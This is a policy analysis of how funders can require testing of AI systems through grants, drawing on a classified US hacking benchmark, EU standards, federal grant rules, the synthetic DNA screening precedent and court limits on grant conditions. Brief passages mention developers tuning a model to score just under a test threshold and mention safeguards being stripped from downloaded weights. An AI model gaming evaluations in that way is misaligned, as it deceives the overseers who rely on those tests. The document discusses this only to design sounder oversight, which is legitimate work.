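The fastest route in the table produced a test that outsiders can't see. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that a model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and that the government then asks participating developers for access up to 30 days before they first release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

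The White House finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but didn't publish it. By September 3, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit connected with the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI* (Hale, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy attacked the framework, and critics complained that the agencies had revealed little about their testing.

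There are good reasons to keep parts of a hacking test secret. Published tasks can leak into training data, and a detailed list of them could help an attacker. A developer that knew the exact threshold might also tune its model to score just below it. An unpublished test can work well for the agency that holds it, because the agency can run the same test on each new model, compare the results and decide which models need a closer look.

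A test of hacking ability can't serve as a standard if only its creators can follow it. Developers can't prepare for it or dispute a mistaken result, other laboratories can't repeat it, and outside experts can't check whether it measures hacking ability or something easier. A city couldn't make it a condition of a grant, since neither the grantee nor its assessor would know what the grantee had agreed to.

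Most of these problems come from hiding the criteria, which is a separate decision from hiding the questions. Driving examiners publish the rules of the road and the pass mark, but not the route a candidate will drive. The government could do the same by publishing the abilities it tests, the scoring method and the likely error rate while keeping the tasks classified, though it might have to keep the exact threshold secret as well.

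The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes two changes. Federally funded research centres would act as outside assessors, with the final decision left to government officials with security clearances, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres have the necessary secure facilities and, under their sponsoring agreements, don't depend on money from AI developers. They would be a useful check on technical errors, but a weaker one on political pressure, because the memo proposes that they be designated by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

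### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

European standards have also drawn complaints about secrecy, though milder ones. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The European Commission replied that industry's expertise is necessary and cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

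Outsiders can't check either claim. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. The "independents" in the questionnaire could include consultants with corporate clients. A head count also gives little indication of who has paid time to write the text.

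Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, the minutes and working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. That is a reason to protect drafts, but it hardly applies to experts' affiliations. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on November 25, 2026, without finding maladministration. Two days later, its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness.

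Smaller organisations mostly lack time and money. The EU funds four bodies that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small firms in standardisation. On average, the consumer body gets €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, which has to cover every subject from toys to AI. The grants do give them some influence. The small firms' organisation leads the JTC 21 group responsible for risk and quality management, and consumer experts sit in all the working groups, though the environmental body seems mainly to observe.

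People who can't join a committee can still comment during the public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) notes that this is open to stakeholders in any member country, even if they don't belong to its standards body. The emergency measures made commenting less useful. If a draft skips the formal vote, CEN and CENELEC will address the enquiry comments in the next version, so a patients' group could report a dangerous omission and still see the standard published without a fix. It would be better to correct safety faults before publication and leave everything else for the revision.

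Price is another barrier. DIN sells the draft on risk management from €173.40 (DIN, 2026) and the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 (DIN, 2026). These sums are trivial for a company but might matter to a charity that wants to follow ten standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose them, but only once it has cited them in the Official Journal. People can't demand free access until the text is final, so they may have to pay to read a draft while they could still change it. A funder can solve this for its grantees by buying their copies.

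The last weakness is that standards can go out of date before they are reviewed. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, which is reasonable for products that change slowly but too slow for AI tests. OpenAI stopped supporting SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 18 months after it was published. If a committee had started work on a standard based on the benchmark the day it appeared, and had kept to ISO's fastest schedule, it would have published the standard just as the benchmark was discredited.

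The standard should therefore contain only durable material. Bisconti and Galisai recommend general standards for methods and evidence, with separate profiles that set the measures and limits for each sector. A medicines profile could define dangerous advice, while the general standard described how to sample and report. The test questions should be kept out of both and held by an organisation that can replace them as soon as they leak. The funder would have to trust that organisation a good deal, since whoever chooses the questions largely decides how hard the test is.

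### A checklist for the funder

Before a funder names a standard in a grant, it should be able to answer yes to five questions.

1. **Is it published?** The grantee, its supplier and an outside assessor must all be able to read the criteria today. The test questions can stay secret.
2. **Is it stable?** The text should have a final edition with a date. If only a draft exists, the funder should attach a copy and say that later changes don't apply automatically.
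3. **Is it testable?** Two competent laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same system. A standard that covers only the organisation's management can't meet this test.
4. **Is it affordable?** The cost includes the tests and any outside assessor as well as the document.
5. **Is it maintained?** A named body should be responsible for corrections and replacement questions, and it should be able to act in weeks if a test fails.

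For the invented grant, EN 18286 fails the third question and the classified framework fails the first. ISO/IEC 42119-2 is published and has a dated edition, but it doesn't define dangerous advice or set a limit. The funder therefore requires the 2025 edition for planning and documenting the tests, and attaches the department's own procedure and limits as an annex. The department, the assessor and the pharmacy school each need a copy of the standard, which adds 477 Swiss francs to the bill.

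## Choosing which funding to attach the requirement to

Once a funder has a standard it can cite, it has to decide which awards should require grantees to meet it. There are few examples to copy, because US agencies have funded AI for years with almost no terms on how grantees use it.

### What funding notices ask for now

Bateyko and Levy collected the full text of 40,514 funding notices that US agencies posted on Grants.gov, the government's grants website, from 2009 to 2024. They searched the notices for 13 terms from White House memoranda on AI, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found 633 matches. They read these and kept the 407 in which the term was relevant to the grant, about 1% of all those collected.

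Most of the 407 notices funded AI directly. Of these, 124 funded research, 108 funded education and training, 60 funded the creation or use of AI tools, and six encouraged partnerships with business. The other 109 notices funded something else and suggested AI as a way to do it. For example, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed using machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction. Twenty-five of the 407 concerned settings where AI could affect people's rights, such as policing, schools and health care, though a notice rarely has enough detail to show how much a decision would depend on the AI.

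Only nine notices had criteria or restrictions specific to AI. Some called for disclosure. The Department of Energy wanted applicants to describe their AI methods and name the people responsible, and the health department wanted them to show that they knew the federal principles on safe AI. Others discouraged or banned AI. The Library of Congress barred grantees from using generative AI to produce teaching materials, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" for treating polluted water. The closest to a testing condition was in a 2018 notice from the National Institute of Justice, which required grantees building tools against human trafficking to hand over their prototypes for outside auditing at the end of the award. However, the tools could already be in use before the audit.

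One State Department notice restricted AI projects partly because the department had no evaluator who could assess them. A funder without the relevant expertise will find it much easier to ban AI than to set a sensible test for it.

The study leaves out defence and intelligence agencies. The two main science funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, are also absent, probably because they publish notices on their own sites. Agencies don't have to upload the full text to Grants.gov, and the search terms didn't include older phrases such as "big data". The count of nine is therefore a minimum, and the true number of AI conditions in federal grants could be much higher. Still, if agencies routinely set such conditions, more than 2% of the relevant notices would probably have contained one.

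M-24-10, the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, exempted grants even though advocacy groups had asked the White House to include them, so the omission was probably deliberate. It suggested that grantmakers could adopt its practices voluntarily. Bateyko and Levy looked at 22 agencies' compliance plans and found two that mentioned grants, both in passing. M-25-21, the Trump administration's replacement, also leaves out grants.

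### Grants that buy AI without mentioning it

Some public housing officials monitored their residents with facial recognition cameras funded by a grant programme that wasn't about AI. HUD had given out the money in 2023 to reduce crime, and the officials used recordings of lease violations to justify evictions. When members of Congress demanded that HUD intervene, it replied that the officials had broken no rules. The grant's terms prohibited neither facial recognition nor using the cameras for other purposes. After the backlash, HUD banned automated surveillance in future grants.

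A funder that attaches testing conditions only to its "AI programmes" can miss AI systems bought with other grants. It needs to consider what grantees could buy with the money, and to look most closely at grants that pay for equipment, software or services to the public. It also has to decide early, because agencies can rarely add new rules once funding has begun. The condition should appear in the funding notice so that applicants can work out what it will cost them.

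### What the award is worth to the applicant

A testing condition has no effect on an applicant that would rather go without the money. An applicant will accept it if

*V* − *A* > *C* + *D*

where *V* is the value of the award, *A* is the value of the applicant's best alternative, *C* is the cost of the tests it would not have run anyway, and *D* is the cost of the delay.

For the invented health department, *C* is the $60,000 testing budget. If testing delays the launch by three months, and the project team costs $20,000 a month while no patient can use the service, *D* is another $60,000. The department gives up $120,000 to receive $1,000,000, and it will accept if it has no other source of money.

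The answer changes if a second funder offers the department $950,000 with no testing condition. The first grant is only $50,000 larger, and meeting its condition costs $120,000, so the department is $70,000 better off taking the smaller grant and skipping the tests. A funder acting alone can therefore drive applicants towards less careful funders. It can prevent this by agreeing on a common condition with the other funders in its field or, at greater expense, by paying for the testing on top of the grant. Covering the $60,000 testing bill would still leave the department $10,000 better off with the unconditional grant, so the funder would also have to shorten the delay.

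Delay is often the larger burden. All the figures below are invented and are based on the assumption that each applicant values the award at its face value and has no alternative.

| Applicant | Award | Extra testing | Delay | Total cost as a share of the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City health department | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | 12% |
| University laboratory | $500,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | 10% |
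| Start-up | $250,000 | $40,000 | $300,000 | 136% |
| Large AI company | $8,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $50,000,000 | 638% |

University laboratories are the easiest to influence, since many couldn't operate without grants, and a delay of a few months seldom ruins a research project. The size of the award matters too. At most agencies in Bateyko and Levy's study, the average ceiling for AI-related awards was between $250,000 and $8 million. A $30,000 test would use 12% of the smaller sum and less than 0.4% of the larger. The funder should therefore start with its larger awards, or pay separately for tests on small projects that could be dangerous.

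Public agencies are also good candidates for the requirement. They often use AI on people who can't go elsewhere, such as tenants and patients, and they don't lose sales when testing delays a deployment. However, they can avoid the condition more easily by moving money within their budgets. A city could spend the grant on nurses, buy an AI assistant with its own money and claim that the condition doesn't apply. To prevent this, the funder can attach the condition to the whole service it supports, whichever account pays for the software.

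The main problem for a start-up is delay. The one in the table spends $150,000 a month and can't sell its product until testing ends, so a two-month delay costs more than the grant. It should refuse the grant even if the funder pays for all the testing. The grant would be worth taking if the funder paid for testing and the tests ran alongside development, delaying the launch by only one month at a cost of $150,000. Applicants for federal transport grants have told Congress that certifying compliance can itself delay organisations or keep them from applying. A badly designed condition may therefore leave the funder with only the applicants that have a compliance department.

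The largest AI companies have little reason to accept a testing requirement in exchange for this funding. The highest average ceiling in the study was $60.3 million, at the Department of Commerce, and it reflected large regional technology programmes. A company with $10 billion in annual sales takes in that much in just over two days. It might accept a condition that required only tests it already ran, but that condition would not change its testing.

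The inequality covers only the decision to accept the money. An applicant that expects nobody to check can sign the agreement and skip the tests, however much the award is worth.

### Reaching developers that don't need grants

Large developers want customers, and the federal government is a big one. The General Services Administration's new AI clause took effect on October 19, though Will reports that contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts. It covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools as well as chatbots. The government's right to suspend a model is broader than in the June draft, which allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. A contractor that fails an assessment could lose its federal sales for as long as the government chooses, which is a stronger threat than losing a grant it didn't need.

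The clause is a weak testing requirement. It gives the government a right to run assessments but doesn't oblige anyone to run them before deployment. The criteria end with "other factors determined by the Government", so a contractor can't know in advance what it must pass. The contractor only has to make "reasonable efforts" to keep the model's answers factual. The agency issued the clause as a deviation from its normal rules, so it can withdraw the clause without a formal rulemaking. A developer that dislikes the terms can stop selling to the government, although few would do so lightly.

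State laws apply whether or not a developer wants government funding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

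None of these duties sets a minimum standard that a model must meet, so a developer can comply by publishing a framework with generous limits and keeping to it. The fines are also modest. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. However, the laws apply to companies that no grantmaker can influence, and what those companies publish should help a city choose a model.

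### How DNA screening became a funding condition

The closest precedent for enforcing a safety standard through grants is the screening of synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how a journalist in 2006 used an invented company name to order a short piece of the smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London. That December, a US federal advisory board recommended tying research funding to the use of suppliers that screened their orders.

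The government chose voluntary guidance instead, because it could update guidance more easily than a law and wouldn't need a regulator. In the guidance, published in 2010, it asked companies to verify their customers and compare orders with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins. Many companies already did so under the industry's own rules. In 2009 two large manufacturers had proposed a cheaper check without human experts, but they withdrew it within months after critics called it less effective than many firms' existing checks.

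A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most companies were following the guidance. It also noted that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of US customers, so a rule restricting which companies they could buy from would give the remaining companies a strong incentive to comply. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones were inconsistent.

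President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI finally made screening of synthetic DNA purchases a condition of federal grants, even though the order's AI policies exempted grants. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) called for screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". From April 26, 2025, researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from companies that followed the framework. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* warned researchers to expect the condition from the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy, among others, so a laboratory could hardly avoid it by applying to a different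 agency.

Verification was the weak point, since suppliers declared their own compliance. The executive order had required NIST to produce technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests, but neither agency had done so by the time President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

In May 2025 a new executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months. Experts disagreed about what applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues say that the May order revoked the funding requirements, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis, treats the framework as current until its replacement. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a federal health department page, said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. A university buying DNA that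 summer had good reason to be unsure whether it still had to check its supplier.

The replacement came on November 5, 2026. Recipients of federal life-science funding, and the organisations they pass money to, will have to buy from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) with a system that NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a provider of research training, the health department will maintain a public list of approved suppliers. A laboratory manager can therefore comply by buying from a supplier on the list.

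A federal grantee that violates the U.S. DNA screening policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This greatly increases the government's leverage, because a university that might risk a single $500,000 grant won't risk all its federal funding to save money on DNA.

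The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so NIST has about 11 months to get the standards and tests working. Under the previous order, it went about 15 months without producing the specifications, and its new duties depend on available funding. But before the new policy came out, Mehta and Hopkins reported that NIST had already spent several years developing benchmarks for screening tools, with encouraging results. They argue that without valid tests, a screening requirement could become a paperwork exercise that adds no security.

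### Why the DNA condition has leverage

The DNA condition binds researchers, who only have to choose a supplier from a list, but the suppliers do most of the work. A supplier that stays off the list loses every customer with federal life-science funding, by a common estimate about three-quarters of the US customer base.

The 75% estimate is less reliable than it looks. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* applies it to customers and notes that no official figures on federally funded research exist. Mehta and Hopkins apply it to life-science research and attribute it to one expert. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts privately funded work at 25% of research on human pathogens, a much narrower category. None of these figures measures sales, and the federal share of sales could be well below 75% because drug companies, which are among the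 main buyers of synthetic DNA, pay for much of their research themselves. Still, most suppliers could not afford to lose even half of their sales.

The condition also affects foreign suppliers, which have to meet the same rules to sell to federally funded laboratories. US buyers account for roughly 30–40% of the world market, so if three-quarters of US purchases involved federal money, the condition would directly cover between 23% and 30% of worldwide purchases.

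The funding condition still does not cover anyone who buys with private money. A company that serves only private customers can save the cost of screening and undercut competitors that screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers, and major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would do so. The European Commission has proposed such a law, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, whereas the UK has issued guidance without comparable means of enforcement.

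States can use the same method on a smaller scale. In 2022 California required its state university system to write purchasing rules that favour suppliers with safeguards. A Maryland bill would have gone further by certifying suppliers, but its sponsors withdrew it in 2021 after a technology industry group objected to having different rules in different states. An agency or foundation that wants to copy the DNA approach for AI will probably face the same objection, and the best answer is to adopt a test that others already use.

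### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI has a similar supply chain. Thousands of grantees build on models from a small number of developers, and few of those grantees could test a model for dangerous abilities. A funder could publish a list of models that had passed verified tests and require grantees to choose from it. The DNA policy has no such list, even for AI that designs DNA. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the policy places its duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design tools.

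However, the leverage would be much weaker, because large AI developers sell mostly to businesses and consumers. If federal grantees made up 1% of a developer's sales, exclusion from the list would cost it 1% of sales, compared with as much as three-quarters for a DNA supplier. The developer would probably take part if the tests were cheap or it already ran them, and ignore the list if the tests delayed a launch. The approach is more promising for specialised biological models, because universities build many of them with public money and their users are often federally funded too.

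A list would also prove less about AI models than about screening systems. A screening system has the fairly narrow job of recognising dangerous sequences, and NIST can test it on known dangerous sequences. Even this took years to make workable. In 2010 a National Academies report found that nobody could yet predict from a genetic sequence alone whether it would cause disease, and AI can now design sequences that evade lists of known threats. The harm from a general-purpose model depends much more on what people build with it. The list could therefore replace some of a grantee's tests of the model, but none of its tests of the finished system.

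DNA suppliers screen every order, which is more like filtering each answer a chatbot gives than testing the chatbot before deployment. A funder that wants the same protection needs to require both testing and some control over use after launch.

The difference is greatest for models that people can download. Benchtop DNA synthesisers pose a similar problem because they print DNA inside the laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. The new policy requires each machine to refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The manufacturer can build this check into the hardware, although a determined owner might still defeat it. Removing the safeguards from downloaded weights takes only an ordinary server. A list of approved suppliers would therefore do little for these models, and the funder would have to attach the condition to the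 grant that pays for the training.

The hypothetical department isn't training a model, so its funder attaches the condition to the grant for the service. The department is too small a customer to make a large developer change its tests. But it can refuse to buy from a developer that won't share its test results, and developers would find it harder to ignore a hundred cities with the same condition.

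## Writing the grant condition

A condition shared by a hundred cities has to be worded so that every city's lawyer reads it the same way. The wording also has to be consistent across five documents, which a US agency prepares in roughly this order: the funding notice, the application form, the review criteria, the award terms and the payment schedule.

### From the notice to the payment schedule

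A federal funding notice must include a programme description, eligibility rules, review criteria and restrictions. A testing condition belongs in at least three of these parts. Bateyko and Levy describe a mismatch between parts in Point Cloud City, a NIST grant that paid for laser maps of building interiors. The description asked applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely and warn the people inside. The review criteria didn't repeat this and gave points for, among other things, understanding the programme's goals, so applicants had to guess how much their safety plan counted.

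FAS wants agencies to spell out any AI restriction in the notice rather than just refer to another document. This is good advice even when the condition relies on a published standard. The notice can state the duty and the pass mark in two sentences and attach the full procedure.

The notice is also the funder's best chance to impose the condition. Applicants set their budgets by it, and a city that didn't apply because it couldn't afford testing could fairly complain if the winner never had to do any. Once both sides have signed, the agency has little power to change the terms. *Title 2* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2026), which contains the Uniform Guidance, lets an agency adjust the specific conditions of an award after analysing the grantee's risk, compliance record, ability to meet the goals or finances, but it doesn't list a general change in the agency's view of AI as a ground.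 The agency must first explain the new condition, the reason for it, how to get it removed, the time allowed and how to ask for reconsideration.

The agency may revise its risk assessment during the award, and the revision may justify new terms. The funding notice must describe the risk criteria, so the agency should list the use of untested AI among them even if it expects no applicant to use any. It will then have a stronger basis for adding terms if a grantee buys a chatbot in the second year.

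Agencies should normally keep a notice open for at least 60 days, and shouldn't go below 30 without an urgent reason. A notice with a testing condition needs the full 60, because applicants have to get a price from testers and ask model suppliers what they will disclose.

The application form is hard to change because an agency may collect only information that OMB has approved under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and OMB authorises extra collections on a limited basis. It is probably easiest to ask for the testing plan in the project narrative, which applicants already write. There is a precedent for asking applicants about AI. In January 2025, the National Institute of Justice told applicants for a research grant to identify the safety and rights risks of the AI in their own studies.

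Reviewers score applications against written standards. If the testing plan is worth 15 points out of 100, an applicant with no plan can still score 85 and win. The criteria should therefore make an acceptable plan a minimum requirement and use the points only to rank the plans that meet it.

The award must state the performance goals and how and when the agency will assess them, so the limit on dangerous answers fits naturally there. The agency must also communicate "all relevant requirements" to the grantee, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *2 CFR 200 Subpart D—Post Federal Award Requirements* (2025). The rewrite proposed in the Federal Register (2026) could change these rules.

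A fixed amount award suits the payment schedule best, because the agency pays agreed sums when the grantee reaches agreed milestones. This type of award requires measurable goals and good cost data, and an agency can't use it in a programme that requires grantees to share the cost. The agency doesn't routinely check what the grantee spends, and a grantee that completes the work keeps any money left over, so a requirement to spend $60,000 on testing would be weak. The condition should instead specify how many conversations to test and how to grade them.

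The sum held back has to be large enough to matter. If *H* is that sum, *C* the cost of testing and *D* the cost of the delay, a grantee that cares only about money will test when

*H* > *C* + *D*

For the invented health department, *C* and *D* are $60,000 each. If the department skipped the tests, it would be $20,000 better off with $100,000 held back, but $80,000 worse off with $200,000 held back. The formula assumes that a department can't get the money without a proper report.

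A large holdback can also tempt an honest grantee to make its results look better than they are. The funder can reduce the temptation by holding back the money for costs that arise only after launch, such as staffing the pharmacist's line. If a department fails the tests, it has to wait for the $200,000, but it doesn't yet have the bills that money would cover.

### The Energy Department's clause on synthetic DNA

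Few real grant conditions resemble the one the invented funder needs. The closest is in the Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), a letter with instructions for its grants officers on what to put in notices and awards for life-science research. Grantees must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, or machines that make them, from companies that "attest to implementing" the government's 2024 screening framework.

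| Part of the clause | Energy Department's grant term | What the medicines grant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them | The assistant, its later versions and any replacement |
| Standard | The 2024 framework | A dated edition and a way to change it |
| Who tests | No test, since suppliers vouch for themselves | The department, with an outside check |
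| Evidence | A signed statement, on a website or sent to the grants officer and grantee | A full report before launch |
| Who pays | No provision | A separate sum for testing |
| Duties passed on | To organisations that receive part of the grant | To the model's supplier as well |
| Confidentiality | No provision | Secret questions and public results |
| Waivers | No provision | Written, reasoned and limited |
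| Failure | No provision | Repair, retesting and delayed payment |

The term is short, its wording nearly matches the notice's, and a laboratory manager can comply with it in an afternoon. But only the award term requires someone with authority at the supplier to sign the statement, so an applicant who read the notice would learn of this requirement only after winning the grant. The dates for phasing in the rule (sequences of 200 nucleotides or more within 30 days, and 50 or more by October 13, 2026) appear in the letter to officers but not in the term that grantees sign. The term should include them so that grantees don't have to find a second document to learn when their duty starts.

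The grants letter covers only new awards. For contracts, the Department of Energy gave its officers separate instructions for new and existing awards.

### Which systems, and which edition

Coverage is harder to define when a laboratory has more than one source of money. The Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed several matters that the DNA condition had left unclear before the agencies' terms came out in 2025, including whether a laboratory with both federal and private money could use the private money to buy from a company that didn't screen, and how the condition applied to a person who places an order for somebody else. The centre advised using suppliers that screen for all purchases.

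An AI clause has to settle the same questions in its own text. If it covers the whole service, regardless of who pays for the software, it will apply even when budgets are mixed. The clause should also apply when someone else hosts the page, such as a hospital that puts the city's assistant on its own website. It should specify what is excluded, such as staff trying made-up questions.

The choice between a dated edition and the standard "as amended" is harder. The Energy Department named a dated framework, and President Trump rescinded the order behind it two months later. When Brookhaven National Laboratory updated its contract terms in February 2025, they still included its *Clause H.49* (2024), the version for contractors, with the 2024 framework as the standard. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order to revise the framework, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) asked the White House whether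 it had done so, because nobody outside could tell. A grantee in those months was bound to an ageing text but could at least read it.

The words "as amended" keep the condition current, but they also bind the grantee to terms nobody has written yet. The replacement policy of November 2026, which includes verification by NIST, is much stricter than the one grantees had accepted. "As amended" might not have covered it, because the government replaced the framework with a policy of a different name, and a lawyer could argue that a replacement is not an amendment.

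A dated edition is the better default for a two-year grant. It needs an update procedure in which either side can propose a newer edition, both must agree to it, and the funder pays any extra cost. If a test turns out to be faulty, the funder should be able to suspend the launch without the grantee's consent until both sides agree on a repair.

### Testers, evidence and suppliers

The Energy Department's term accepts a supplier's own statement that it follows a screening framework. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this allowed "dangerous gaps" and asks for third-party audits and stress tests. Its point holds even if few suppliers lied, because a statement that a company follows a framework doesn't show how well its screening works. For the medicines assistant, the department can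 run the tests, but the clause has to give someone else the right to examine them.

The clause also needs deadlines for both sides. The department should deliver its report well before the planned launch, and the funder should have a fixed time to accept it or list its defects. Without the second deadline, a slow funder could leave the department paying for an idle project team, at an invented cost of $20,000 a month. If the funder is late, the grant's end date should be extended. Treating silence as acceptance would be simpler, but it could let the assistant reach patients before the funder has reviewed the report.

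A grant condition that passes duties on to others needs to use the right legal term for them. The Energy Department's grant term applies to "subrecipients", organisations that carry out part of the funded project. An AI model's supplier is normally a contractor, so the same wording in an AI grant would not cover it. The DNA term still works because it tells the grantee which suppliers to use. The medicines clause should instead list what the department's contract with its supplier must contain.

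The department must keep the test questions secret if it wants to reuse them, and the patients' messages are private. But a report that only the funder sees does not help other cities. Public-records laws make secrecy harder, since anyone may request documents that a US agency or city holds, subject to exemptions. The assessor can inspect the questions on the department's own computers, so that the funder keeps no copy, and the department can publish the scores and a description of each type of failure.

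A clause should allow waivers for cases where compliance is impossible. The Energy Department's term gives a researcher no way to ask for an exception if no attesting company can make an unusual molecule. A waiver in the medicines grant might cover a test that can no longer be run, perhaps because the assistant has stopped storing conversations. The funder should approve any waiver in writing before launch and publish the reason.

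The Energy Department's term doesn't state a consequence for breaking it, although an agency has general remedies for any broken term. The White House's May 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, goes much further. It requires agencies to add four terms to every life-science research grant and contract, including one in which the recipient agrees that compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions. That word comes from the False Claims Act, under which a person who knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. The government has to prove that the falsehood mattered to payment. The term is meant to make this easier, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label doesn't settle the question.

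This is a severe term for a city health department. A team that fears triple damages may refuse the grant or let lawyers write the test report. If a funder uses such a term, it should limit the certification to facts the grantee can know, such as "this report includes every test we ran", because the department can't honestly certify that the assistant is safe.

### Legal limits on federal conditions

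US courts have set several limits on what the federal government may demand in return for money. A carefully drafted AI testing condition can stay within all of them.

A grant condition must first give clear notice of its terms. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities relied on a "bill of rights" in a federal funding law. The Supreme Court held that the law was too unclear to bind the state. It compared federal grants to contracts, which a state can accept only if it knows the terms. In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), parents who had won a case against a school district couldn't recover their expert's fees because the funding law didn't give states clear notice that they might have to pay them. A testing condition should therefore specify the duty, the standard and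 who pays. Even a clear condition may not bind a state if the statute behind it is unclear, since some federal appeals courts have held that an agency's regulation can't cure that defect.

The condition must also relate to the purpose of the money. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court accepted that the drinking age was related to safe travel and considered the pressure mild. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, risked losing all their existing Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. The Court found this coercive. A term requiring a city to test the assistant it offers under a medicines grant is plainly related to the grant. A term requiring the city to test its parking chatbot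 would be hard to defend, as would a threat to cut off a state's other health funding.

Free-speech limits on grant conditions matter most for private grantees. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the government required groups that took money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement for the American groups that had sued. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control what a grantee says outside the programme. An AI funder can require a charity to test a medicines assistant that the grant supports. It would run a serious legal risk if it required the charity to endorse AI regulation, or to submit a privately funded campaign chatbot to a government test for political bias.

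Finally, an agency needs authority from Congress to impose the condition. From 2017 the Justice Department tried to require cities and states to cooperate with immigration officers as a condition of a police grant. Several appeals courts held that Congress hadn't authorised the conditions, though one upheld them. That grant was distributed by formula, which leaves an agency less discretion than a competition does. The drafter should find the sentence in the programme's statute that supports the testing condition and cite it in the notice.

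| Limit | State grantee | Private grantee |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice | Applies in full | Courts use the same comparison with a contract |
| Relation to the programme's purpose | Applies | Seldom the main issue |
| No coercion | Applies | Doesn't apply in this form, since it protects states |
| Free speech outside the programme | Generally not a right that a state can claim | Applies |
| Authority in statute | Applies | Applies |

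Courts have let cities and other local governments rely on the rules about clear notice and statutory authority, but it is less settled whether a city can argue that a grant condition is coercive.

A private foundation faces none of these constitutional limits, because they restrain only the government. It can invite a single applicant, ask whatever it likes on the form, and negotiate the pass mark informally. It also doesn't need OMB's approval or a 60-day notice. This makes foundations good places to try out a new clause before an agency adopts it.

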